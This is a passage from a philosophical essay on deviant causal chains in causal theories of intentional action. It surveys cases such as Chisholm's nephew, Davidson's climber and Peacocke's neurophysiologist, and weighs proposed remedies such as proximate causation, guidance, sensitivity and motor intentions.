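# Deviant causal chains and accidental success in causal theories of intentional action

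## The causal theory of action and the cases that challenge it

In a deviant causal chain, an intention causes what the agent intended, but in a way that makes the result unintentional. Such chains matter most to causal theories of action, on which behaviour is an intentional action because of how the agent's mental states caused it. These theories answer a question that Ludwig Wittgenstein raised and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses to introduce the philosophy of action: what remains if one subtracts the fact that someone's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it? On a causal theory, what remains is that the person's wanting or intending to raise the arm made it go up, whereas a spasm could make it go up without being caused by any such mental state.

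Roderick Chisholm published one of the first deviant cases in 1966. As Stout (2005) retells it in *Deviant causal chains and causal processes*, a man wants to kill his uncle to inherit a fortune. This desire agitates him so much that he cannot steer his car properly, and he runs over and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Stout points out that the causal theory's conditions seem to hold, since the desire for the uncle's death made the nephew's body move in a certain way and the movement led to the death. But the nephew did not know his uncle was in the road, and he did not kill him intentionally.

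Chisholm's target was a definition of purposive action whose classical formulation he credited to the philosopher C. J. Ducasse. In the 1920s, Ducasse tried to distinguish purpose from mechanism in *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*, using three conditions: the performer believes in some law, for instance that if X happens then Y will happen; the performer desires Y; and the belief and the desire jointly cause the performance of X. A prospector who digs because he wants gold, and thinks that digging will probably turn some up, acts on purpose. A water tank whose float valve restores the water level does not, because the tank has no beliefs or desires. If X is "the nephew kills his uncle" and Y is "the nephew inherits", all three conditions hold, so the definition counts the collision as a purposive killing. Chisholm preferred a rival view, on which the agent, and not some state or event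 inside the agent, causes an action.

### Davidson's argument for "cause"

The causal view fell out of favour between Ducasse and Chisholm. Many philosophers of the 1950s, influenced by Wittgenstein, held that giving someone's reason means making their behaviour intelligible, and that this has nothing to do with naming a cause. A. I. Melden added what became known as the logical connection argument. He argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but we cannot describe an act as intentional signalling without mentioning an intention or desire to signal, so the desire cannot be the cause.

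Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) did much to revive the causal view. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) reprints it with later essays that revise it. Davidson replies to Melden that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causal relations hold between events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a burn counts as a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun's rays and the burn are still two separate things.

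The causal theory makes two claims about someone who acts for a reason. The first is that the person has what Davidson called a primary reason, which consists of a "pro attitude" and a belief. The pro attitude is a favourable stance towards actions with a certain feature. Davidson meant the term to cover moral principles, settled tastes and passing urges, and even a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever thinking it worth doing. The belief is that the action has the feature. Together the two rationalise the action, in the sense that they show what there was to be said for it from the agent's point of view. The second claim is that the primary reason causes the action.

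Reasons rationalise an action only under some descriptions of it. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counted these as one action with several descriptions. The man's wish for light rationalises his flipping the switch but not his alerting the prowler, which was unintentional. A causal theory therefore has to explain under which descriptions an action is intentional.

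Davidson's main argument for a causal theory starts from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Suppose that he went only for the haircut. Both pairs of attitudes justify the trip equally well, so justification cannot separate them. He went *because* he wanted a haircut, and Davidson argued that the only promising account of this "because" is the ordinary causal one. The same point applies to Melden's own example of a motorist who raises an arm before a turn. The motorist knows that he ought to signal, knows how, and raises his arm, but this doesn't establish that he raised it in order to signal.

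As Speaks (2004) observes in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, this argument rests on the lack of an alternative, so a good alternative would weaken it. Philosophers who explain action by goals rather than causes have since offered one. They appeal to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Larry, for example, would have gone to Gus even if Gus had sold no soda, and would have stayed at home if Gus had not cut hair. A causal theorist will want to know what makes those conditionals true, if not that Larry's desire for a haircut caused him to go and his desire for soda did not. The goal theorists answer that the purposive structure of action makes them true and needs no causal foundation. The dispute is still open, but Davidson clearly established that a fit between reasons and behaviour is not enough.

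Davidson did not establish, or claim to establish, that an action is intentional whenever a matching attitude and belief cause it. Speaks sets out the logic by assuming that people act intentionally exactly when they act for a reason. On Davidson's thesis, anyone who acts for a reason has a matching attitude and belief that cause the action. Together these imply that every intentional action is caused by such a pair, but not that everything such a pair causes is intentional. Davidson added a footnote to the 1963 paper to cancel any suggestion that his conditions were jointly sufficient.

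### How the classic cases meet the bare definition

Without the converse, the theory gives only part of an account of intentional action. Adding it would give a bare definition, on which behaviour is intentional under a description if, and only if, attitudes that rationalise it under that description cause it. Di Nucci (2013) stresses in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that not just any mental cause will do, because the content of the belief has to fit the description. A man who flips a switch because he thinks that turning on the light will brighten the room does not yet have a reason for *flipping the switch*; he also needs a belief about the switch. The deviant cases are awkward for the definition because they meet this requirement too.

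The nephew wants a fortune and believes that killing his uncle would bring him one. That desire and belief caused what he did, and they rationalise it under the description "killing his uncle". The causal theorist can perhaps avoid this counterexample, because Davidson's wording requires a belief about the action actually performed, and the nephew had no belief that hitting this pedestrian would make him rich.

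Davidson's case from the 1973 essay "Freedom to Act" makes that escape harder. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens. He did not choose to let go, and did not do so intentionally, yet his attitudes were the right ones, were about exactly what happened, and caused it. Ignorance cannot explain the problem here, since the climber knows who is on the rope and what loosening his grip would do. Davidson did not think it would help to add a further mental step, a want to loosen the hold, between the first attitudes and the movement. One would still have to ask how the first want produced the second, and how the second produced the loosening. Keil, in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, makes the same point about intentions: the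 climber might form the intention to drop the man at once, and his nerve might fail immediately afterwards.

The third case also appears in "Freedom to Act", where Davidson credits it to Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone, meaning to kill him, and misses widely, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The gunman wanted the victim dead and believed that pulling the trigger would bring this about, and the want and the belief caused him to pull it. The theory correctly counts pulling the trigger as intentional. But the shot led to the death, so on Davidson's view of descriptions pulling the trigger was also killing the victim, just as flipping the switch was also alerting the prowler. Under that description too, the gunman's attitudes rationalise what he did, and they caused it. The definition did not count alerting the prowler as intentional,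 because the man at the switch had no wish to alert anyone, but it wrongly counts the killing as intentional, because the gunman did want the victim dead.

These cases count against the bare definition only if it is meant to capture what people ordinarily mean by doing something intentionally, which is the aim that makes the theory interesting. A defender could instead stipulate that "intentional" means whatever the definition picks out, and Keil grants that a definition, taken purely as a definition, is neither true nor false and so has no counterexamples. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson later wrote that the attitudes must cause the action "in the right way", though he doubted that anyone could specify the way. Causal theories of other things, such as perception, have the same problem. If seeing a scene is having an experience that matches the scene and was caused by it, then a scene that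 happens to trigger a hallucination of itself raises a problem much like the climber's case.

### Intending, attempting and achieving intentionally

Talk of "intentional" behaviour conflates three things that the cases show to be distinct: having an aim, acting on it, and achieving the result intentionally. In an example from "Intending", someone may intend to build a squirrel house but never do anything about it, in which case he only has the aim. When he nails two boards together with the intention of building the squirrel house, he is acting on the aim, or attempting. For him to achieve the result intentionally, the squirrel house must also come about in a way that makes it his intentional doing.

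Davidson introduced the wild-pigs case while discussing David Armstrong, who had asked what must be added to "he tried to do it" to get "he did it intentionally". An obvious answer is that the attempt caused the result. In the wild-pigs case, the gunman intended the death and his attempt caused it, but he did not bring it about intentionally.

The climber, by contrast, makes no attempt. In Davidson's version he has a want and a belief, and perhaps no intention. Keil gives him the intention, but his hands still open before he has done anything. Likewise, the nephew may intend to kill his uncle some day, but the fatal drive was not an attempt to kill him. So a person's aim can cause its own fulfilment without the person ever having tried to achieve it.

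### Where the chain goes wrong

Philosophers usually sort the cases by where the causal chain goes wrong. In basic deviance, of which the climber is the standard example, the fault lies between the mental state and the bodily movement, so the agent arguably performed no action. In consequential deviance, as with the gunman and the pigs, the agent does act intentionally, and the fault lies between that action and its later result. According to Keil, which cases matter depends on what the theorist is trying to define. If the task is to define bringing about a particular thing intentionally, both kinds of case are counterexamples. If it is only to define acting intentionally at all, the climber is still a counterexample but the gunman is not, since he certainly did something intentionally when he pulled the trigger.

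The literature has several names for the two kinds, which Keil collects:

| Author | Fault before or in the movement | Fault after the action |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | internal | external |
| John Bishop | basic | non-basic |
| Alfred Mele | primary | secondary |
| Myles Brand | antecedential | consequential |

These labels do not quite coincide. The distinction depends on whether the agent has already acted when the deviation begins, whereas "internal" and "external" suggest that it depends on whether the deviation occurs inside the body. Keil cites an example of Ralf Stoecker's in which a man tries to cure his nausea by injecting himself with an ineffective substance. He handles the needle so clumsily that the pain makes him vomit, and the vomiting cures him. Everything after the injection happens inside his body, but he has already performed an action, and its result came about by the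 wrong route, as with the pigs.

Chisholm's nephew is hard to classify. Keil groups him with the gunman because the reckless driving is itself an intentional action. That is a fair point, but the nephew, unlike the gunman, did not act in order to kill. The agitation that links his desire to the car's path looks much more like the climber's failure of nerve, and even more so if he loses control of the car altogether, as in Stout's version. The case probably contains two separate faults, one in how the desire affected his driving and one in the coincidence that put the uncle in front of the car.

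A third kind of deviance is mistaken-identity deviance, in which success depends on a false belief about who or what one is acting on. Mele calls it "tertiary waywardness". In "Intending" Davidson describes a man who wants to fly to London, England, and fails because he boards a plane with "London" on its sign that is bound for London, Ontario. In a variant of the story, two mistakes cancel out. The sign reads "Lisbon" and the traveller misreads it as "London", but the ground crew has hung up the wrong sign and the plane is going to London, England. He boards the plane he wanted only because he is wrong about which plane it is. Christoph Lumer, whose classification Keil reports, points out that "deviant causal chain" is strictly a misnomer here, since the fault lies in the agent's assumption and not in any link between intention, movement and result. Lumer prefers "deviant realizations of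 intentions".

Lucky success is a separate problem because the causal chain does not deviate. A novice aims at a distant target that he would miss ninety-nine times in a hundred, and the bullet flies exactly as he planned and hits it. He has not mistaken the target, and his hand did what he meant it to do. Any lack of confidence on his part does not by itself make the hit unintentional. Davidson imagines a man who presses hard on his pen in the hope of making ten legible carbon copies, with no confidence that he is succeeding. If the copies are coming out legible, Davidson says, the man is certainly making them intentionally. But the copier may well have a fair amount of control over what reaches the tenth sheet, while the novice has very little over where the bullet goes. Davidson distinguished what a person can do in the broadest sense, blind luck included, from what a person can do reliably.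 Since the novice's shot follows his plan, any doubt about whether he hit the target intentionally has to come from his lack of ability.

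## When the chain goes wrong between the intention and the movement

Davidson's climber gets what he wants without acting to get it. To explain why the loosening of his grip is not an action, a causal theorist needs a condition that it fails and ordinary actions meet. Pointing out that he lost control of his hands doesn't help much, because control is one of the things the theory is supposed to explain. John Bishop, whose *Natural Agency* (1989) contains one of the most detailed attempts at a repair, held that a satisfactory analysis must avoid all reference to actions, exercises of control and the like. Keil complains that many proposed solutions break this rule.

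Davidson's case also needs more detail, because the climber's nerve can fail at different points. Keil reports four versions from Alfred Mele, in all of which the climber has already formed the intention to let go now. In the first, his brain never sends any signals to his muscles. In the second, it sends signals that don't arrive but unnerve him, and he quickly loses the intention. In the third, he keeps the intention, but his nervousness briefly deprives him of control over his hands. In the fourth, the signals arrive and his fingers start to move, which unnerves him so much that his grip gives way. Mele holds that the climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner in any of these versions.

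### Leaving no room for nerves

Myles Brand proposed to exclude cases where nervousness intervenes by requiring an intention to be the proximate cause of the bodily process, with "no causal space" between the mental state and the start of the physiological chain. Mele put forward a similar condition in 1992, requiring that forming the intention be the proximate cause of the action. A climber whose hands open before his muscles have received any signal fails this condition, because his nervousness comes between the intention and the movement.

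But it is hard to say what the condition permits. Bishop doubted that proximate causes make any more sense than proximate points on a line. There is always another point between any two, and many neural events lie between an intention and the contraction of a muscle. Keil adds that a gap between the mental state and the movement does not normally stop the movement from being intentional, so Brand needs to say what must not happen in the gap. "Nervousness" is not an adequate answer because, as Adam Morton pointed out, it can be part of the cause of a genuine action. The climber whose fingers have begun to move also seems to meet the condition, since his intention started the physiological chain directly and the trouble came afterwards.

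One could try to shorten the gap between intention and movement until nothing can go wrong in it. Dorothy Mitchell held that actions come from concurrent intentions, which produce the movement so quickly that the agent experiences the two together. Bishop saw no reason why such an intention could not, "at the very last minute", make the agent move involuntarily in just the way intended. Magill raises a different objection in *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*. Causal theorists want intentions to cause actions because intentions give the agent reasons for acting, and a reason counts in favour of an action while the agent can still choose whether to do it. If a state leaves no time for thought before the movement begins, it is difficult to see how it could be a reason for anything.

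In 1983, John Searle proposed a theory that makes the causal connection part of what is intended. He distinguished a prior intention, which someone may form days ahead, from an intention in action, which accompanies the movement. The content of an intention in action refers to its own causal role. Someone who raises an arm intends, roughly, that the arm go up as a result of this very intention. If something else makes the arm go up, the intention is not fulfilled, even though the arm is where the agent wanted it.

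This explains why a climber with only a want, or only a prior intention, does not act. It is less helpful with a climber who has an intention in action and then loses his nerve. That very intention does cause his hold to loosen, by way of his nerves, and the self-reference requires only that the intention cause the movement, by whatever route. Searle therefore added that the intention's content must be continuously effective "under its Intentional aspects", or roughly, as an intention to do this particular thing. Keil treats this addition, so far as it concerns the link to the movement, as a restatement of the proximate-cause condition. That seems a little hasty, because the requirement also concerns why the movement fits the intention, and an unbroken chain could satisfy Brand's condition without satisfying Searle's.

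An example of Christopher Peacocke's, which Magill discusses, shows that it also matters which intention one has in mind. Freud's servant decides on Monday to break his master's vase on Wednesday. He knows that once he has picked it up he will become nervous enough to drop it, and he relies on this. He also decides to keep an ordinary intention to break the vase, and then forgets that his plan depends on his nerves. On Wednesday he picks up the vase, still intending to break it in the normal way, and drops it because he is nervous. Peacocke concluded that the release of his grip was intentional relative to Monday's intention but not relative to Wednesday's. Magill thinks this confuses what the servant intended to happen with what he did. The servant did intend on Monday that his grip should fail, much as one can intend any event that one's actions will make likely. But the failure of his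 grip was not something he did, relative to any intention. His action was picking up the vase. Magill seems to be right, so a nervous movement does not become an action because it was part of the plan.

### Guidance while the movement lasts

In Harry Frankfurt's version of the problem, a man at a party means to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery to begin, and when the moment comes his hands tremble with nerves and the drink spills. Frankfurt argued against causal theorists in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that whether a movement is an action depends on whether it is under the person's guidance as it occurs, not on what came before it.

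According to Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when it is guided by a mechanism that is ready to compensate for interference with its course. The widening of a pupil in dim light would count as purposive in this sense, but the person does not do it. In an action, the person must do the guiding, not merely some mechanism inside them. Guidance does not require the person to make any adjustments. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. The car is still moving under his guidance, provided that he is prepared to intervene and able to do so more or less effectively.

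The climber fails this test if his hands would have gone on opening whatever he did. Suppose instead that his grip begins to slip from nerves, he notices, and he could easily tighten it but lets it slip because he wants the man gone. On Frankfurt's account, he then guides the rest of the movement, as the driver guides the coasting car. This seems right, since he intentionally let the man fall even though he did not intentionally start the slipping. The proximate-cause condition has trouble with this variant because it mainly concerns how the movement began.

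Causal theorists and their critics disagree about whether guidance repairs the causal theory or replaces it. Mele argues that the driver could not be "satisfied" with the car's course without some desire or intention about it, and that we can count this attitude as a cause of the coasting. Di Nucci replies that Mele has shown only that we *may* attribute an intention to coast, whereas the causal theory requires the driver to actually have one. The driver might intend only to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting does not get in the way. On a theory like Davidson's, a general intention to get home does not rationalise the coasting, because it is not about coasting. This is a good objection to the strict form of the theory, but the driver's readiness to intervene still seems to depend on his wanting to get home, and a less strict causal theorist could accept that dependence as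 enough.

Kieran Setiya's 2007 condition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes guidance in a causal theory. When someone performs a basic action, he wants to do it, and the desire "not only causes but continues to guide" the behaviour towards its object. The climber does not meet this condition, because his desire makes him nervous and then plays no further part. One of Magill's examples gives some reason to doubt that a desire must do the guiding. Someone who feels a cramp coming on decides to do step-ups at the bottom of the stairs, starts thinking about something else, and ends up halfway up the staircase. He had no intention of climbing the stairs and no reason to, but his legs were not moving by themselves, and his steps were as coordinated as in ordinary stair-climbing. Magill concludes that he climbed the stairs intentionally. If so, guidance can be present without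 the desire Setiya requires.

The guidance condition faces two further difficulties. The first is that "guide" sounds like something an agent does, in which case the condition explains action in terms of action. The usual reply is to describe guidance as a control system that compares the movement with what the agent intended and corrects any difference. Irving Thalberg had suggested that an intention must sustain an action as well as start it, and Bishop spelled this out in terms of feedback from the muscles. The second difficulty is that some actions, such as blinking on purpose, are over before any feedback can arrive. So continuing correction cannot be necessary for every basic action, and readiness to correct does not help when no correction could come in time.

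### Sensitivity to what the agent intends

Peacocke (1979) and Bishop (1989) tried to distinguish action by how the movement depends on the intention. The sensitivity condition requires that, for every content in some range around that of the actual intention, if the agent's intention had had that content, the movement would have been the one that would carry it out.

If the climber had intended to let the rope out slowly, or to open his left hand first, his nerves would have loosened his grip in the same way, so the condition fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related kind of sensitivity, to circumstances rather than to the content of the intention. The climber would not have released his hands differently if the rope had been stickier, and he would not have changed what he was doing if he had realised that a safety latch fastened the rope to his hips.

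Sensitivity avoids the main difficulties of the other two conditions. The number of events between the intention and the movement doesn't matter, so long as differences in the intention still produce differences in the movement. An intentional blink can meet the condition without any feedback, because the person would have closed the other eye if they had intended to.

Whether the climber meets the condition depends on which alternative intentions are considered. If the only alternative is an intention to hold on, he meets it, because that intention would not have frightened him and his hands would have stayed shut. The natural remedy is to consider finer alternatives, but some agents have few of them. A climber with an artificial hand, for example, might be able only to clamp or release it. He acts when he releases it at will, but not when his nerves trigger the release, yet in both cases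 the hand releases if he intends to release and holds if he intends to hold. A defender of the condition can probably restore the difference by varying the timing. If the climber had intended to let go on a count of three, the hand would have opened on three in the first case and too early in the second.

Sensitivity also does not require reliability. Peacocke imagined a person whose brain contains, only by chance, a substance that stops neural messages from becoming scrambled. His movements match his intentions only because of this substance, which he could easily have lacked, but he still moves intentionally. He meets the sensitivity condition because it concerns only what would happen if the intention were different and the machinery stayed the same.

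Keil sets accounts of this kind aside because they require more than Davidson's theory provides. On that theory, causation holds between events however they are described, and counterfactual dependence on an intention's content is not a relation of that sort. Keil also objects that agents do not know, while deliberating, whether their behaviour would have varied. The first objection is correct, but it matters mainly to someone who wants to keep Davidson's metaphysics. The second seems weaker. A movement has to meet the condition to be an action, but agents do not need to establish that it does before they act, any more than they need to know how their muscles work.

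### When a second person completes the chain

Peacocke himself supplied the most troublesome counterexample to sensitivity. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from the patient's brain and decides to stimulate the nerves to produce exactly the intended movement. If the patient had intended a different movement, the neurophysiologist would have produced that one. The movement is therefore fully sensitive to the patient's intention, but Peacocke denied that it is the patient's intentional action, because agents must originate what they do. He proposed to exclude the case directly by requiring that the chain from intention to movement not run through another person's intentions.

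Bishop thought the ban excluded too much. He imagined a patient whose brain controls the body through an external device. Some wires in the device break, and an assistant holds the ends together until someone can solder them. The patient's movements now depend on somebody else's intentional action, but it would be odd to say that the patient has stopped acting, because the assistant is doing what a length of nerve would do.

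The proximate-cause condition does not reliably distinguish the two cases. It would exclude the neurophysiologist, who steps in between the intention and the nerves. But it would also exclude the assistant if the broken wires were at the very start of the path, and their location should not matter.

Bishop's answer was that the neurophysiologist pre-empts the patient's control, whereas the assistant makes it possible. To put this in causal terms he looked at where the feedback goes. When an ordinary person reaches for a cup, information about the position of the arm and the state of the muscles returns to that person's brain. In the neurophysiologist's case it goes to the neurophysiologist, who does the monitoring and correcting. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* quotes the full definition that resulted, which Bishop presented as the "Final Breakthrough". In simpler words, a person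 performs a basic intentional action if, and only if:

1. the person has a basic intention to do it;
2. the intention causes behaviour of the kind that the action involves;
3. the causal mechanism satisfies the sensitivity condition; and
4. if the mechanism involves feedback, the signal returns to that person's own central mental processes "if to anyone's".

The "if" at the start of the fourth clause is there to allow for blinks and other movements that are too quick for feedback.

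*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* argues that the definition still fails to exclude the case of the neurophysiologist. He already passes the patient's intentions on to the nerves, and he could also pass the feedback on to the patient's brain. Every clause of the definition would then be met, even though the neurophysiologist would still be deciding how the patient's body moves. Bishop could deny that a second agent can carry signals in this direction, but he allows the assistant to bridge the gap between brain and body, and it is hard to see why a person could bridge it only one way.

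The same work describes a counterexample with no second agent. Someone watches what appears to be his own arm through mirrors and fake images, guides his movement by what he sees, and happens to move exactly as he intends. In a 1963 study, T. I. Nielsen produced a similar illusion by showing people a stranger's hand moving in step with their own, which they firmly believed was theirs. In the counterexample, the feedback reaches the right brain but does not come from the right arm, so the match between movement and intention is an accident. Bishop could require the signal to originate in the movement itself, but he would then have to say what it is for a signal to carry information about its source in the right way, which is the problem of deviance in perception again.

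Magill raises a simpler objection with a case in which the intervener detects the patient's intention to blink and triggers the blink. A blink needs no feedback, so the fourth clause holds trivially, even though the intervener has blocked the patient's direct control just as before.

Magill therefore argues that Peacocke's ban never excluded the assistant. The patient's movement depends on the assistant's intention to hold the wires, but the causal route passes through the wires, not through that intention. In the neurophysiologist's case the route does pass through his intention, since he has to learn what the patient intends and then decide to produce it. Magill also imagines a censor who can break the circuit whenever he disapproves of what the patient is about to do. Magill sees no reason to deny that the patient acts when the censor lets the signal through, since we do not deny that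 people act when someone merely refrains from restraining them.

The distinction between depending on an intention and passing through it is plausible, but some cases fall in between. Suppose the assistant keeps the wires apart and touches them together only when she feels a pulse arrive. The signal still travels along the wires, but it also prompts her decision to let it travel. Under Magill's distinction, it is not clear whether the route passes through her intention.

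Buckareff (2025) argues in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* that whether a second agent undermines the first agent's agency depends on what the second agent is trying to do. Neuroscientists who guarantee an outcome because they want it themselves undermine the first agent's agency, and so does a machine that carries out their wishes. A prosthesis does not, because it has no aims of its own and functions as part of the agent. If the neuroscientists had pledged to do only what serves the agent's goals, whatever they themselves wanted, Buckareff would treat them like the prosthesis and hold that they and the agent share responsibility. Bishop was stricter about the original case, saying that how the body moves remains wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even when he adopts a general policy of matching the patient's intentions. It is not obvious how a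 policy of matching differs from a pledge to help, so the two philosophers may disagree about the central case while agreeing that pre-emption destroys agency.

Buckareff's interest in the case comes from the debate about free will. Derk Pereboom, who argues that responsibility is incompatible with causal determinism, describes neuroscientists who press a button just before Professor Plum starts to deliberate. This makes his reasoning more selfish and ensures that he decides to murder Ms. White. Pereboom takes Plum to have made the decision, though not freely. Buckareff argues that Plum made no intentional decision at all, because the path from his intention to make up his mind to his intention to kill runs through the neuroscientists' intentions. The comparison seems stretched, because Peacocke's neurophysiologist takes over everything between the intention and the movement, whereas Pereboom's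 neuroscientists bias reasoning that Plum still goes through.

### Causing a movement in virtue of content

Schlosser tries to explain why the climber's movement is not sensitive to his intention. In *Bending it Like Beckham*, he describes a structure common to these cases. A mental state *R* rationalises an action of some type. *R* causes an intermediate state *N*, such as nervousness, and *N* causes a movement *M*, which would have been an action of that type if *N* had not caused it. He had proposed in 2007 that *R* must cause and explain the movement in virtue of *R*'s content. The climber's intention causes his hands to open, but nervousness has no content about what his hands should do, so the movement is not a response to what he intended.

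Ordinary actions also come about through events without content, such as the firing of nerves. Schlosser argues that treating this as an objection confuses levels of explanation. The firing of nerves belongs to a lower level, where it makes up the causal process that psychology describes as an intention causing an action. Nervousness belongs to the same level as intention, where it is a separate link in the chain.

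Torbjörn Tännsjö objected in 2009 that the problem also arises within ordinary psychology. When he kicks a ball, his desire to kick it causes many leg movements that just happen, without responding to the content of that desire. If every such movement had to respond to the content of an intention, hardly anyone would ever kick a ball intentionally.

Schlosser replied that Tännsjö had found parts of the action, not a causal intermediary. A part of a kick cannot cause that kick. The intention has to cause the whole kicking movement in virtue of its content, while what psychologists call a motor programme unconsciously initiates and guides the details. This answers the objection as Tännsjö stated it, but Di Nucci finds a further difficulty in the same example. Although nobody plans to lift a leg by exactly twelve centimetres, the kicker, if asked afterwards, would hardly deny that he had in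 some way meant to, since it was part of kicking the ball. If these details are intentional, then people do some things intentionally that are not part of the content of their intentions. The causal theorist can reply that only the kick is intentional, not the details, which seems tolerable.

Tännsjö suggested that no general solution is necessary, because each type of action has its own standard for the right causal chain. Letting go of a rope requires control over the hands, an ordinary kick requires less, and bending a free kick as David Beckham did requires something different. Schlosser thinks one condition covers all of these. The trained player's intention to bend the ball produces adjustments that an intention merely to kick it would not have produced, so the adjustments are responses to the intention's content. The player may still fail, because the underlying mechanisms are not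 very reliable, but the condition does not require an intention to guarantee success. Bending the ball is also not a basic action, because one does it by performing a certain kind of kick, and only the kick has to come from the intention in virtue of the intention's content. Schlosser also points out that Tännsjö never says what the separate standards are.

Di Nucci disputes the claim about the climber. The climber becomes nervous because of what he intends. An intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him. It is no coincidence that a decent person shakes at the thought of killing a companion, or that someone who shakes loses his grip. The content of the intention explains why he is nervous, and his nervousness explains why he loosens his grip, so the content does seem to explain the movement.

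This objection shows that "in virtue of content" is too loose as it stands. A fairly good reply is that the content explains why the climber was frightened, but not why the movement *fits* the intention. Had he intended to cut the rope, he might have been just as frightened, and his hands would have opened just the same. The fit between what he intended and what happened is therefore a coincidence, even if neither step is. But this reply explains efficacy in virtue of content by appealing to how the movement would have varied with the intention, which is the sensitivity condition again. The neurophysiologist case then becomes a problem again too, because he acts on the content of what he reads, so the patient's intention does seem to bring about the movement in virtue of its content.

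### Attention and motor intentions

More recent proposals use cognitive science to explain how the mechanism works, which the earlier conditions do not. Joshua Shepherd, for instance, traces deviance to failures in the causal pathways responsible for flexible agency. Wu argues in *Experts and Deviants* that causal theories have left out attention. Anyone who looks around before acting faces what he calls the Many-Many Problem: there are many things to act on, and many things to do with each of them. To act, the person has to couple one input, such as the sight of a mug, to one response, such as a reach. An intention helps to solve this problem by biasing which couplings occur. Wu considers selecting an input to inform a response a form of attention.

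There is good evidence that intentions affect attention. Alfred Yarbus (1967) tracked people's eyes as they looked at a painting under different instructions. When asked to remember the clothes, they lingered on the figures. When asked to remember the objects in the room, they looked at the objects, and when asked to estimate how long the man in the picture had been away, they looked at the faces. These results don't directly concern deviance, and the step to deviance is philosophical. Under Wu's condition, an agent exerts control in doing something if it results from an intention to do it and that intention solves the Many-Many Problem by directing "appropriate attention-mediated coupling".

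Chisholm's nephew does not meet this condition. His intention to kill his uncle never directs his attention to the man in the road, so what he sees of his uncle does not inform his steering. Wu adds a version in which the uncle's brightly coloured fur coat catches the nephew's eye. Drivers tend to steer towards what they are looking at, so the nephew swerves into him. Here the nephew's attention to his uncle does guide his steering, but he is not in control because the coat, rather than his intention, directed that attention.

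The climber is harder to fit into Wu's account because he is not responding to anything he sees. Wu suggests that letting go of a rope requires selecting the current state of one's hand and using it to produce the next state, and that this is an unconscious kind of attention to the body. He expects many readers to find this controversial and offers a weaker version, which requires only that the intention inform the selection, whether or not the selection counts as attention. The weaker version is easier to accept, but it makes the account depend on coupling rather than attention. Suppose that the climber's intention makes him attend closely to his hand, and that this unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His intention has directed his attention to the right place, so he fails the condition only because the coupling is not "appropriate", and that word needs the same explanation as "in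 the right way".

Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, divide intentions into three levels. A distal intention settles on a goal and a plan, perhaps long in advance. A proximal intention fits the plan to the current situation and starts the action. A motor intention represents the immediate goal and the movements that will achieve it, in a form that the body can execute directly. All three monitor the action while it is going on. In an example from Wayne Davis, a suitor intends to kneel to propose, but when he sees his beloved he is overcome with emotion, feels weak, and sinks to his knees. Mylopoulos and Pacherie hold that in many such cases the chain lacks a motor intention, as it does here, where the suitor's legs give way without one guiding them.

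Magill had reached a similar view by a different route. He argues that the climber loses his nerve because he is aware of what he is about to do. The right kind of cause must therefore be a mechanism whose operation agents are not directly aware of, so that it cannot frighten them. Motor intentions could be such a mechanism, since they are at least partly unconscious. Magill accepts that this handles only cases in which a state like nervousness interferes, so he also needs Peacocke's ban.

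Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions* (2017), objects that some of these motor states are not intentions, because they break constraints that intentions should meet. Agents cannot always become conscious of them or integrate them with their other attitudes, which makes it hard for the states to be consistent with the agent's beliefs and plans. Mylopoulos and Pacherie largely concede the points about consciousness and integration. They answer that motor intentions are indirectly consistent with the agent's beliefs and plans, because the proximal intention constrains which motor intentions the agent forms, and the three levels of monitoring normally catch discrepancies.

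That answer depends on the link between the levels, which is its weak point. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* explains that ordinary intentions have contents one can put into words, whereas motor representations have a motoric format. Theorists disagree about how the one kind turns into the other, and the paper reviews four proposed solutions to this "interface problem". Deviance could recur at the interface, since the climber's nerves might set off the motor intention for opening the hand, which would then run perfectly. Mele's climber whose fingers have begun to move is a further problem, because his chain plausibly did include a motor intention before his nerve failed. To exclude his case, the theory has to require that the motor intention go on controlling the movement, which brings back the guidance condition at a finer scale.

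### Which cases remain

The conditions that best rule out the climber's case tend not to rule out the neurophysiologist's. The climber's nervousness breaks the fit between what he intends and what his body does, whereas the neurophysiologist deliberately preserves that fit. So it may be a mistake to look for a single fault in both cases. A theorist could hold that the climber's movement does not respond to his intention, while the patient's does but belongs to somebody else's action.

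| Condition | Cases it settles | Cases it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Proximate cause | The climber whose nerve fails before his muscles receive a signal | The climber whose fingers have begun to move; helpers or devices at the start of the path |
| Guidance | All four versions of the climber; the climber who could stop his grip slipping and does not | Intentional blinks; the neurophysiologist, unless one can say whose guidance counts without mentioning control |
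| Sensitivity | The climber; intentional blinks; the assistant with the wires | The neurophysiologist |
| Sensitivity with Bishop's feedback clause | The neurophysiologist as Peacocke described him | A neurophysiologist who relays the feedback; a blink that someone else triggers; the mirrors |
| Efficacy in virtue of content | The climber, if "in virtue of content" means that the movement varies with the intention; the kick | The neurophysiologist |
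| Attention | The nephew, with or without the coat | The climber who attends to his hand and is unnerved by it |
| Motor intention | The suitor | The climber whose fingers have begun to move; nerves that set off a motor intention |

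## When the chain goes wrong between the action and its result

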